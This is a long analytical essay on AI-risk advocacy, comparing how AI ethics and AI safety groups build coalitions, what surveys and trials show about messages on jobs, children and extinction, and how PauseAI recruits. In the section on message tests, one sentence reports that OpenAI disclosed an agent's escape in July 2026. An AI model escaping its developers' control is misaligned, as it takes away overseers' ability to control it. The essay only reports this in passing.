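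According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse material, though it would not rule out a catastrophe. The committee's concern does not show that such distraction has happened. California's legislators passed laws on chatbots and on catastrophic risk in the same session, but nobody has counted the hearings, staff hours or drafting time that either subject took from the other. Researchers could start with ControlAI's briefings, comparing what lawmakers did about present harms before and after they met the group.

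### Who has worked with whom

Little joint work is on record, and most of it concerns child safety. The Heat Initiative, Parents RISE! and Design It For Us, which campaign to protect children and young people online, all signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. They accepted a text that includes a ban on superintelligence, though signing commits them to very little. People from both camps also signed an open letter on deepfakes in 2024.

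Far fewer AI ethics organisations have joined. The Center for AI and Digital Policy signed the declaration, but in May 2026 the list of signatories did not include the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society, AlgorithmWatch or the Distributed AI Research Institute. None of them is known to have publicly refused, so they may have objected, lacked time or not been invited. Some progressives are openly uneasy about Humans First, another signatory.

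Whittaker is the most surprising signatory. Three years after her remark about a ghost story, she endorsed a declaration that would prohibit superintelligence. She signed as president of the Signal Foundation, and her endorsement doesn't bind the AI Now Institute, where she is chief advisor, according to AI Now Institute's *Meredith Whittaker*. She may not have changed her mind. The declaration never mentions extinction, and it has a section on concentrated power, which has long been her subject.

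AI ethics groups also have their own coalitions. The AI Now Institute joined unions, climate groups and a foundation named after a child in signing Demand Progress' *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption November 19* (2025), which asked Congress not to override state AI laws. When the institute helped launch a rival to President Trump's AI plan, its co-executive director, Amba Kak, summed up the coalition's questions as "What about our jobs, our air, water, our children?", according to the institute. A safety group that opens with jobs and children is therefore making an appeal that an AI ethics group already makes alongside allies who trust it.

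A few organisations belong to both networks. The American Federation of Teachers signed both the letter to Congress and the declaration. Design It For Us and the Center for AI and Digital Policy joined Data & Society in a letter to the Senate majority leader that Check My Ads published. Groups like these will probably make the introductions if the two camps ever start working together regularly.

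### The case for a common front

Advocates of a common front think the camps can disagree about extinction and still want the same things. A researcher on solar geoengineering argued in 2023 that if today's AI is a crude product that its makers oversell, companies do harm by letting it make decisions about people's lives. The same companies may kill everyone if it is close to superintelligence. In both cases, the researcher argued, a few firms are taking risks with other people's lives without asking them, and the remedy is to slow their research, reduce the hype and subject them to public scrutiny.

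Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gives a more practical reason. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that she thought her union could have pushed for child safety on its own but could put only so much pressure on lawmakers. She thought lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, churches and some political opponents joined in. The Future of Life Institute kept AI companies out of the New Orleans meeting for a related reason. It had found that corporate interests tend to dominate any meeting they attend.

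An alliance between people who care about present harms and people who care about extinction could win a majority, but it could also be split. Imagine a council of 100 members, of whom 30 care about present harms and another 30 about extinction. Neither group can pass anything alone, but together they have 60 votes for a bill that deals with both. If the other 40 offer the first group a good law on chatbots in return for dropping the rest, that bill gets 70 votes. The alliance holds only if the members who care about present harms would turn down most of what they want for the sake of a danger many of them think is imaginary.

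The two camps can oppose the same companies without sharing an aim. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible has reason to make companies pay for the damage they do, but may have no reason to stop them. Wind farms harm wildlife, as one sceptic of the common front pointed out, but most people conclude that builders should site them carefully, not stop building them.

The camps come surprisingly close on one point, since both would let the public refuse superintelligence. In 2023 Lazar and colleagues asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for creating "god-like" AI at all. The declaration would forbid superintelligence until it has strong public support.

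The two camps disagree more about who should have access to powerful models. Narayanan objected to the 2023 letter partly because he expected its exaggerations to make companies lock their models down even more, which he thought would make security risks harder to address. Many people who fear extinction from AI want tighter control over the most capable models, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute helped to found, promises AI that is "safe, open, and fair". Its members will have to decide how open a model can be while still being safe.

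## Which messages move people to act: the surveys and experiments

Both sides of the dispute over messaging rely on a prediction about their audience. Sherman expects parents to act when somebody talks to them about their children, and Alfour expects people to act once they learn that AI could kill them. Researchers can test these predictions by giving different messages to similar groups of people and recording what each group does.

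Most surveys about AI measure how worried people are, which is easier to measure than whether they will act but is a poor substitute for it. A woman may tell a pollster that she is very concerned about AI taking jobs and then do nothing because she thinks it is up to her to retrain, while a neighbour who hardly ever thinks about AI may spend a weekend collecting signatures against a data centre. Since the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers have tried to measure something closer to action. Both found that messages about extinction did worst, but they disagree about how well messages about jobs do.

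### Eighteen messages, four at a time

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 American adults online. They had written 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas many would give everything high marks on an ordinary rating scale. A message scores around zero if people pick it as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

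Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction scored lowest. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so their exact wording may not matter much.

Wording strongly affected the mental health score. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average is zero. The extinction score also depends on only three sentences, and someone else might have written better ones.

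Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children have "the highest potential to mobilize people". They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured only which messages people picked, not whether anyone took either action.

The method also exaggerates small differences. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 people in a hundred to write to their representative, and a message about extinction would get 11. If respondents could sense even that slight difference, they would keep picking jobs over extinction, and the two scores would be far apart. One theme would come first even if all six were useless. So the test is decent evidence of how Americans would rank these messages, but it doesn't measure how many supporters a campaigner would lose by opening with extinction.

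The paper's summary describes extinction as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Americans over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Opening with extinction is probably a worse choice for a volunteer at a parents' meeting than for one on a university campus.

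Weapons of mass destruction scored higher than inequality and mental health, which fits poorly with the authors' claim that people turn away from reminders of death. The authors suggest that worries about global security raised the score. If so, a safety group could open with a catastrophe that people already recognise, such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon, without mentioning jobs or children. The weapons theme did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

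All four authors work for organisations with an interest in how people talk about AI. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to make responsible AI "a human priority" (Seismic Foundation, *On the Razor's Edge*, 2025). Jai Bhambra is at Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had already said in July 2025 that people see AI as a threat to their relationships and their children's prospects. The authors wrote both the messages and the conclusions, and people who expect a theme to win may unintentionally write better messages for it, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

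### Willingness to act in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In *How to Mobilize People on AI Risk*, a funding request on the website Manifund, the group wrote that most people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and want more regulation, but few join a campaign or put pressure on politicians. It proposed to test which harms would move more people to act. It would ask participants what they intended to do and also give them something to do, such as signing a petition or joining a group.

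The finished trial, from March 2026, had 3,467 British participants. Social Change Lab registered it in advance and assigned the arguments at random, so the groups reading each one were otherwise alike. If one group was more willing to act than another, the argument it read is the likely cause.

ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* includes the group's own short account of the study. Participants read about 11 harms, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. On the group's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

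These scores measure each argument relative to the strongest one. They cannot be percentages of people, since environmental harms would then have persuaded everyone. If the scores are proportional to the number of extra people each argument moved, environmental harms moved about seven times as many as extinction. But that could mean 21 people in every hundred against 3, or 7 in every thousand against 1. The first gap should matter a lot to a campaign, and the second very little.

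The number of arguments also makes small differences between them hard to detect. If each participant read only one, roughly 300 people read each argument. With groups that size, and about a quarter of people signing a petition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points between two arguments. The order in the middle of the list is therefore less certain than the difference between the top and the bottom.

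More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This is better evidence of mobilisation than anything in the American test, because signing is an action rather than a prediction about oneself. But it is a small act, and the petition was right in front of them. The total also combines readers of all the arguments, so it does not show that people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. Some signers would presumably have signed without reading anything.

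Social Change Lab found that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was. It randomly assigned the arguments people received but not how angry they felt, so perhaps people who were already inclined to act also got angry more easily. The finding still makes sense, because an angry person usually has somebody to be angry with, such as the company that wants the town's water, while someone frightened of superintelligence may have no idea what to do about it. Most warnings about extinction describe what the machine might do. The finding suggests that campaigners could instead talk about the executives who say their product might kill everyone and keep building it. McCoy of Humans First already believes the common complaint is close to this.

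The trial did not test an argument about children and companion chatbots. Its argument about relationships, which scored 38, is a poor substitute because people react very differently to a lonely adult using a chatbot than to a fourteen-year-old using one. Accounts of the trial do not list sexual deepfakes among the arguments either, but many more participants wrote angrily about child safety in their own words during the week when the scandal over Grok's fake nude images was at its height. The best available trial therefore provides little evidence about two of the three harms that safety groups argue over most, though it does suggest that a week of news can change what people are angry about.

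Social Change Lab has interests too. In the year before its proposal, its funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, which has since given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups that organise around data centres and AI. Social Change Lab's founder used to work with Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group. An organisation with this background might write a better argument about the environment than about other topics. Registering the plan in advance makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the 11 arguments were equally well written.

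### Did fear of losing control collapse?

The Seismic Foundation's survey is much larger than either message test, but it measured worry rather than responses to messages. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about what AI would do to relationships, and 57% about jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% that their child might befriend one. The survey took place before the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family sued over his conversations with a chatbot.

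A more dramatic figure from this survey has circulated among safety advocates. In 2026, a technology founder who wants them to lead with everyday harms wrote that, according to Seismic, public concern about loss of control had halved in two years, from 67% to 36%, even though safety groups were talking about extinction more than ever. If that were true, it would seriously weaken the case for ControlAI's approach, because it would mean that the public had heard the warning and become less worried.

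The founder gave no wording for either question, and Seismic's own staff describe the trend very differently. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same Seismic survey and a 2023 British government survey as evidence that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%. They are unlikely to have missed a collapse. Seismic also did its fieldwork in a single month, so any figure for two years earlier must come from another survey.

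Comparing different surveys can easily suggest that concern has fallen when it hasn't. If one pollster asks whether people are concerned about humans losing control of AI, most will say yes. If another asks people to choose the dangers that worry them most from a list, far fewer will choose loss of control. Different groups can also give very different answers to an identical question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two polls that used the words of the 2023 statement on extinction. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. The next year, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Because the polls sampled such different groups, they don't show that concern fell by 30 points in a year. The fall from 67% to 36% is equally weak evidence of a change in opinion without the wording of both questions.

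Seismic also used its survey to work out who might act. It asked people to place themselves between the two statements in each of 15 opposing pairs. The analysts combined the answers into fewer underlying attitudes, so that a subject with several similar questions would not count several times. They then fitted a statistical model that treats the public as a mixture of overlapping groups and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each one. They chose 20 groups using a formula that rewards a close fit to the answers but penalises extra groups.

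Seismic singled out five of these groups because their members worried about AI, or thought it threatened their jobs, and were also more likely than most to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of them. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, mostly have mid-level office jobs, use AI eagerly and fear that it will soon do their work. The "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older and better off. They worry less about their own jobs than about the world their grandchildren will live in, and 57% of them are concerned about AI making decisions in war.

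Seismic's finding that World Guardians tend to act helps a campaigner with a small advertising budget decide whom to target, but not what to put in the advert. World Guardians vote and sign petitions about many things, so they would probably respond better than average to an appeal about jobs, and perhaps to one about extinction. The finding doesn't show which message would make people act who otherwise wouldn't.

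### Why jobs win one test and not the other

| Study | What participants did | Jobs | Children or relationships | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic Foundation, five countries | Said what concerned them | 57% concerned | 60% concerned about relationships | Around 60% or 36%, depending on who reports it |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, United States | Picked the most and least compelling messages | First of six themes | Children second | Last |
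| Social Change Lab, Britain | Read arguments, reported willingness to act and could sign a petition | 58 out of 100 | Relationships 38 | 14, last of 11 |

Advocates disagree over jobs partly because worrying about a harm doesn't always lead people to act on it. Social Change Lab found that job loss was the harm people mentioned most often without prompting, but that it made them much less willing to act than environmental damage did. A worker who fears for her job usually has no hearing to attend and no official who can decide the matter. She can write to her representative, but it isn't obvious what she should ask for.

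Autonomous weapons show the same gap between what people fear and what moves them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported in March 2026 that Social Change Lab had also found these weapons to be the issue most likely to make the British public see AI as a threat. But the environment came first when the question was about action. A campaign that chose its message from a list of people's fears would have chosen weapons, apparently the wrong issue for prompting action.

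Experiments outside this dispute also suggest that changing people's opinions is a separate task from changing their behaviour. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 participants, researchers used conversational AI models to persuade people on various subjects and to get them to sign real petitions or donate to charity. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour. A test that measures only attitudes could therefore miss the message that is best at getting people to act.

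The difference between worry and action doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test a message about the environment, the theme that won in Britain. They also surveyed Americans, and they think inflation and the cost of living in the United States helped jobs come first. The American respondents compared messages side by side, while the British participants spent time reading. Any of these differences could have changed the order. To find out which did, someone would have to run the same test in both countries with the same list of harms.

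Extinction came last in both studies despite these differences, which is the most solid result in the research so far. It fits what Sherman and McCoy would expect. It offers little evidence about ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers, but it is a reason not to open with extinction in a mass advert or leaflet, at least if the aim is to get as many people as possible to act on AI.

### Three hundred marchers and 1,800 signatures

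Some advocates think recent campaigns already reflect the results of these experiments. The same founder who reported the fall in concern saw the result of the British trial "written in behaviour" in the contrast between a protest and a petition. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. At around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project did not go ahead.

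But the London march was about more than extinction. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies may develop AI. One of its founders, Frieda Lurken, also co-founded Extinction Rebellion. As the crowd walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, speakers talked about jobs, children, corporate power and extinction. Many marchers told Transformer they were worried about data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work. The organisers asked for binding citizens' assemblies as well as a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

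The march covered many causes but drew only 300 people, or 500 over the whole day by Pull the Plug's count, so present harms did not draw a large crowd either. The "Freeze AI" walkout in October had a similarly broad message and drew only about two dozen people in San Francisco. But PauseAI's protest in London the summer before the march had attracted only a few dozen. The march's broader message may have helped it draw more people, but so may eight months of news about AI.

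It is also much easier to sign a petition than to spend a Saturday walking around King's Cross. Extinction does rather better when petitions are compared with petitions. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence soon had more than 50,000 signatures. Those came from the whole world, while the 1,800 signatures on the other petition came from one small town, so the town was far more mobilised for its size. Still, the larger petition shows that people will sign a call for action on superintelligence.

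The townspeople's main advantage was that they had a decision to influence. A company that wants to build a data centre needs planning permission, a water permit and the votes of local officials who may soon face re-election. Residents know when the council will meet and what it can refuse. They also expect the building to bring noise, traffic and higher electricity bills. Gallup found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant, according to ZNetwork. In Seattle, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium. Messages about extinction could not point people to a comparable decision, because no town council can vote on superintelligence.

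The comparison also starts from a success. Someone looking for a striking example will notice a petition that stopped a project and overlook those that only forty people signed. A fair test would randomly assign households in the same town to receive leaflets about electricity bills, children or extinction, all making the same request. Differences in replies would then come from the message rather than the council's timetable.

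Even a complete victory for residents may not reduce the risk of extinction. In 2021 Meta proposed a data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. The council approved it, but voters then gave a majority to a local party that opposed it, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and Meta gave up in July 2022. The Netherlands then restricted data centres of more than 70 megawatts to two sites. This limited where companies could build in the Netherlands, but a company can still train a dangerous model in another country.

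### From a petition to a ban

None of these studies measured whether opening with deepfakes, children, jobs or extinction makes people more likely to support a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Social Change Lab used a petition for AI regulation, which could mean anything from limits on water use to a ban. The Future of Life Institute polled people about a ban, but everyone read the same wording, so the results can't show which opening works best. Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about AI's dangers, not support for a law.

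The most persuasive message could easily depend on what people are asked to support. For example, an argument about children might persuade 30 people in 100 to sign something, 5 of whom would also back a ban on superintelligence. An argument about extinction might persuade only 10, but 8 of them would back the ban. A group should then lead with children if it wants the most signatures, but with extinction if it wants the most support for the ban. These numbers are invented, but no published result rules them out.

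The closest evidence comes from an online experiment in the United States, in which Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and colleagues tested messages about AI's effect on the environment. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies for AI-enabled technology. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made very little difference. So messages about present harms can change which policies people support, at least when the policy addresses the harm in the message. However, support for subsidies is very different from support for a pause, and the team did not compare messages about environmental damage with messages about extinction.

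Campaigners should probably expect small effects from any short message. When researchers tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans, six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and none increased donations. AI models raised petition signing by nearly 20 points in other experiments, but those participants had a conversation, and signing is easier than donating. If the format matters this much, safety groups may be arguing too much about which harm to feature in adverts and too little about whether to buy them. A volunteer who can answer questions about extinction might do better than a polished video about children, though nobody has tested that either.

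Nor has anyone shown that these effects last. The American respondents finished their comparisons in one sitting, and the British participants were offered the petition soon after reading the argument. A ban on superintelligence would need supporters who still cared months later, when lobbyists were telling their representatives that the law would give China the advantage. To learn whether any message creates such lasting support, researchers would have to contact participants again after several months and ask them to do something harder than signing a petition, such as attending a meeting.

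The results are also getting old, since both message tests ended before OpenAI disclosed its agent's escape in July 2026. Advocates can now point to examples of loss of control in the news, as they could for the danger to children after the first reports of chatbot suicides. If somebody repeats the tests, extinction may still come last, but the gap could well be smaller.

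## Whether people recruited over jobs or art come to share the fear of extinction

Since 2023, artists, actors and climate activists have been joining the groups that campaign for a pause, for reasons of their own. Organisers have had to decide, without waiting for a follow-up study, whether to try to change those reasons.

### The protest at Meta

In September 2023 Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, organised a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco because Meta was publishing its language models for anyone to download and alter. In the argument that followed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety, one reader objected that the campaign used the word "unsafe" so broadly that it misled people. Another agreed, and said advocates should argue directly about extinction because polls already suggested that many voters would listen. This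 reader thought advocates would gain nothing by "hiding under the banner of fearing moderate harms", and could lose a lot if lawmakers dealt with those harms and ignored extinction.

A third commenter replied that nobody was hiding, and that present harms and extinction risk both come from the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. The commenter wanted governments to treat the most advanced models like nuclear power plants, which must meet a long list of safety conditions before they can operate. Adding a copyright condition in return for artists' help in passing such a law would, in the commenter's view, be an ordinary political partnership, and every condition would also gain some time.

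How long a condition delays AI development depends on how hard it is to meet. A company can satisfy a copyright rule by paying for licences, and then train whatever model it likes. Payment wouldn't satisfy a rule requiring the company to show first that it can control the model. One law could easily include both rules, but a legislature that kept only the copyright rule would produce the outcome the critic feared.

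### A pause for any reason

Elmore describes PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want to halt the training of more powerful models "for whatever reason they may have". Its community includes artists angry about copyright, members of the actors' union who want to protect their digital likenesses, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. Elmore's main fear is extinction, and she says most leaders of the PauseAI groups share it. She also worries about the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious, but members don't have to share either concern. She considers the feud between AI ethics and AI safety "silly", because a pause would help with both sets of problems.

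Someone "highly skeptical" about extinction asked Elmore how her movement planned to appeal to people like them. This person did not expect a sudden leap to superintelligence soon, but did worry about misinformation, plagiarism, worsening online services, job losses and harm to the climate. Elmore replied by describing the coalition. The sceptic could support a pause while remaining sceptical about extinction.

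The offer is honest, but a pause would do less for this person than Elmore implied. Existing image generators would still imitate artists, and existing chatbots would still produce misinformation. One critic of the PauseAI groups argued that halting only the largest new models would do almost nothing for people with other worries, and that halting image generators would hardly affect the risk of extinction. The first claim is too strong for jobs, which a pause would partly protect, but about right for an illustrator whose pictures a company has already used for training.

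The same critic feared that a broad coalition would end up pursuing policies unrelated to extinction. A good reply from another participant was that if the artists and unions were strong enough to take over the coalition, the people worried about extinction were probably too weak to win much without them.

(PauseAI, the international group, broke with PauseAI US in 2026, but over Elmore's public attacks on individuals, not over whom to recruit. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* records the international group's position that campaigners should criticise people's actions and leave their character alone.)

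### The organiser who changed sides

In mid-2025 an organiser at the international group explained on a forum why they no longer hoped that recruits would come to share the fear of extinction.

The explanation was a reply to a commenter who called themselves "just a kid who is scared". The commenter wanted campaigners to start with jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, so that people might "begin to open that door" and become more ready to act on extinction risk. The organiser had thought about this strategy for about a year and decided it was a bad idea.

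The organiser originally expected that anyone who supported a pause, for whatever reason, would eventually come to share the concern about extinction. The organiser based this on a comparison with veganism, believing that people who become vegan for environmental reasons usually come to share the moral concerns about animals. More people will listen to other concerns, so the organiser thought that starting with those would build the movement more efficiently than starting with extinction.

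Recruiting people this way was harder than the organiser expected. PauseAI found a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI", with about 80,000 members, and persuaded the people who ran it to share PauseAI's material. There was "literally zero uptake". A few media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser still didn't know why, but PauseAI had no victories to build on and no momentum. Even with momentum, the organiser added, "we would have been pointed in the wrong direction."

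The organiser now thinks that everything PauseAI does should put extinction "front-and-centre". The group can still protest about something in the news, but it has to bring people's attention back to the risk of extinction. The organiser's example is a protest accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments made at an international summit in Seoul. The organiser admitted that humanity's survival probably doesn't depend on those commitments, but considered the breach current and indisputable. The signs, the speeches and a comic sketch all presented extinction as a major reason to care whether DeepMind kept its word. Even so, the organiser called the protest a compromise between the news and the group's real concern.

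The rule is easier to follow when a speaker starts with DeepMind than with copyright. A speaker can go straight from a company breaking a safety promise to what else it might do with a dangerous system, but has to change the subject to get there from stolen illustrations.

The DeepMind complaint also gave PauseAI something it could present as progress. According to da Rui and Fournes, 60 policymakers signed an open letter from PauseAI's British chapter to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. *Time* covered the letter and established that DeepMind had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed, though Google could have had other reasons.

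### What the Facebook group can show

The organiser's experience is weak evidence about conversion, because the comparison with vegans is about what happens to people after they join, and the artists didn't join. This attempt at recruitment failed, so PauseAI didn't learn whether an artist who spent a year in a local group would start to worry about extinction.

It is also limited evidence about recruitment. It comes from one organisation and mainly one constituency, and nobody posted a message about extinction in a similar group for comparison. The size of the group makes the failure look more decisive than it was, because Facebook doesn't show every post to every member. If 4,000 of the 80,000 artists saw the material, and one in 2,000 of those would normally join, PauseAI should have expected two recruits and would have got none about one time in seven by chance. It might also have missed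 a few people who acted on the post, since da Rui and Fournes say the organisation had no way of tracking participation until it introduced a new email tool.

Da Rui and Fournes themselves cite research that suggests another explanation. People mostly join movements because someone they already trust has joined, and seldom because a stranger asked. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All of them believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, not in how strongly they believed. If this holds for AI, a post from an unfamiliar group would probably have failed with the artists whichever harm it mentioned.

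The organiser also argues that success would have led PauseAI in the wrong direction. Regardless of the artists, this argument assumes that people who joined over copyright would have stayed for that same reason, which is the point in dispute.

Artists may be harder to convert than vegans, because many people who dislike AI think it is useless. They would have to start thinking of AI as powerful before they could fear losing control of it. Transformer met several people at the London march of February 2026 who thought AI was mostly for frivolous things such as making memes. The two groups are similar in how little they give up by changing their minds. Someone who has already given up meat can accept that killing animals is wrong without changing their diet, and someone who already dislikes AI gives up little by deciding that it could kill everyone.

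A worker who expects AI to take her job already thinks it is powerful, so she may come to fear extinction more readily than an artist who sees only theft and bad pictures. If so, the failure with the Facebook group would be a poor guide to how people recruited over jobs will change, but nobody has compared the two groups.

### Jobs first, extinction in the same conversation

By 2026 PauseAI had adopted a version of the approach its organiser had rejected. In its guidance, PauseAI advises spokespeople (everyone who represents the group, whether to a journalist or a neighbour) not to "lead with science fiction". It suggests they start with what people already see, such as AI writing emails, generating images and replacing customer service workers, then say that this is just the beginning and that companies are building far more powerful systems. After that, they are to explain how fast AI is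 improving, why superintelligence may be less than ten years away, and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

This is a much shorter detour than the one John Sherman has in mind. The listener hears about customer service and superintelligence in the same conversation, so the speaker doesn't have to recruit her over jobs and hope she changes her mind months later. Two of the three opening examples are there to show that AI is already capable, not to describe harms.

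PauseAI's second international campaign works in a similar way. Its name, "AI is not just coming for your job", mentions employment and implies a worse threat. Da Rui and Fournes describe jobs as an "accessible entry point" to a deeper conversation about catastrophe. In France, the campaign produced demonstrations in three cities, more than 70 testimonies, an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers and partnerships with six organisations. That is far more than PauseAI got from the artists, but the French chapter also had paid staff and more than a hundred paying members, so the subject may not explain the difference. These figures also don't measure how many participants went on to worry about extinction.

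*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes how people drawn in by other concerns might come to fear extinction. A parent worried about AI companions may learn that nobody can make them reliably safe for children. She may then ask what that means for other uses of AI, and come to understand the wider danger. This is plausible because each step teaches her something about the technology, whereas an artist can win a copyright case without learning how hard AI is to control. But the essay presents the idea as a bet, and gives no example of a parent whose concern grew this way.

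The best available figure comes from a founding director of PauseAI's Australian chapter, who estimated, in a reply to da Rui and Fournes, that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction, and tries to return to that subject when somebody raises data centres. The estimate shows that people will join a group whose main message they don't especially care about, but it doesn't cover how many of them come to care about it later.

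### What happened around the tables

The London march seemed to offer a direct test, because people with different fears marched together and then sat down to talk. PauseAI (2026) said that the marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. One marcher, writing for Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), was a mother and a creative worker who depends on technology for her job. She came as a volunteer for the climate group, and she too described the day as a call for a pause.

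The marchers held an assembly afterwards. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". An attendee flatly denied this in a reply to them. In the attendee's account, tables of about eight people listed their concerns, one person from each table summarised them, and somebody combined the summaries into a longer list. Extinction was on the final list because some people had arrived believing in it, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee didn't think anyone had changed their mind about anything.

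*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), by another attendee who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, supports the view that people recruited over jobs or art do not come to share the fear of extinction. At the writer's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. People at another table said they could all agree only that users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

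One afternoon is very little time to change anyone's view of human extinction, so the assembly isn't strong evidence against the idea that people recruited over jobs or art come to fear it. But it isn't evidence for the idea either, because the marchers already shared a demand beforehand and apparently still had the same differences afterwards about why they wanted it.

The march also risked putting off people who already feared extinction, a drawback that campaigners for a broad coalition seldom consider. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* says that complaints about technology companies in general drowned out the sensible speeches. Its writer might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group they disliked. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the "dilution cost was low" and that more people had come. Both could be right, since a coalition can gain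 several artists for each believer in extinction risk who stays at home.

Miller, who directs PauseAI's British chapter, had expected such misgivings. He wrote that most people in AI safety like broad protests in theory but have doubts once they must work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. He therefore gave PauseAI its own sign-up page and demands at the joint march. The chapter named its next large demonstration, planned for 21 November 2026, the March Against AI Extinction.

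### Supporters and believers

A campaign can try to increase the number of people who support a pause or the number who believe that AI could cause extinction. The two groups overlap, but a strategy that helps with one goal may hurt the other.

Elmore's coalition is the better way to find supporters. It can accept the sceptic who questioned her without asking for a change of mind, so it doesn't matter to her whether environmental vegans are a good comparison. The organiser's rule would probably put the sceptic off, because every sign and speech would be about a danger they consider remote. Supporters are enough for some purposes. A politician who privately agrees with a pause but needs public backing can count letters from artists as easily as letters from people who fear extinction.

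Supporters who fear extinction matter more when a campaign has to change its demand. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it emerged. If that were strict international control of a few secure laboratories that kept developing AI, someone who feared extinction could support PauseAI's new demand. But an artist who had marched to stop AI companies might feel betrayed, as Anton Leicht warned.

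People recruited over jobs or art would also disagree with those who fear extinction about when a pause should end. An illustrator might be satisfied once companies paid for her work, and an office worker once the government guaranteed her income, but neither measure would make superintelligence easier to control.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, describes the real product of its work as a large constituency that understands catastrophic risk, which would also be useful for policies other than a pause. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, he calls for President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with China and for Andy Burnham to convene a summit to agree one. He argues that a precise demand makes a movement much harder to capture.

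A precise demand helps protect against capture from within, because members would notice at once if a leader tried to replace the pause with a copyright law. PauseAI also forbids its chapters to contradict a set of shared documents, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. But none of this would stop artists from leaving if a government offered them the copyright law directly, which is closer to what Leicht fears. They would stay only if they wanted the pause for its own sake, and for most of them that would probably mean coming to fear what more powerful AI could do.

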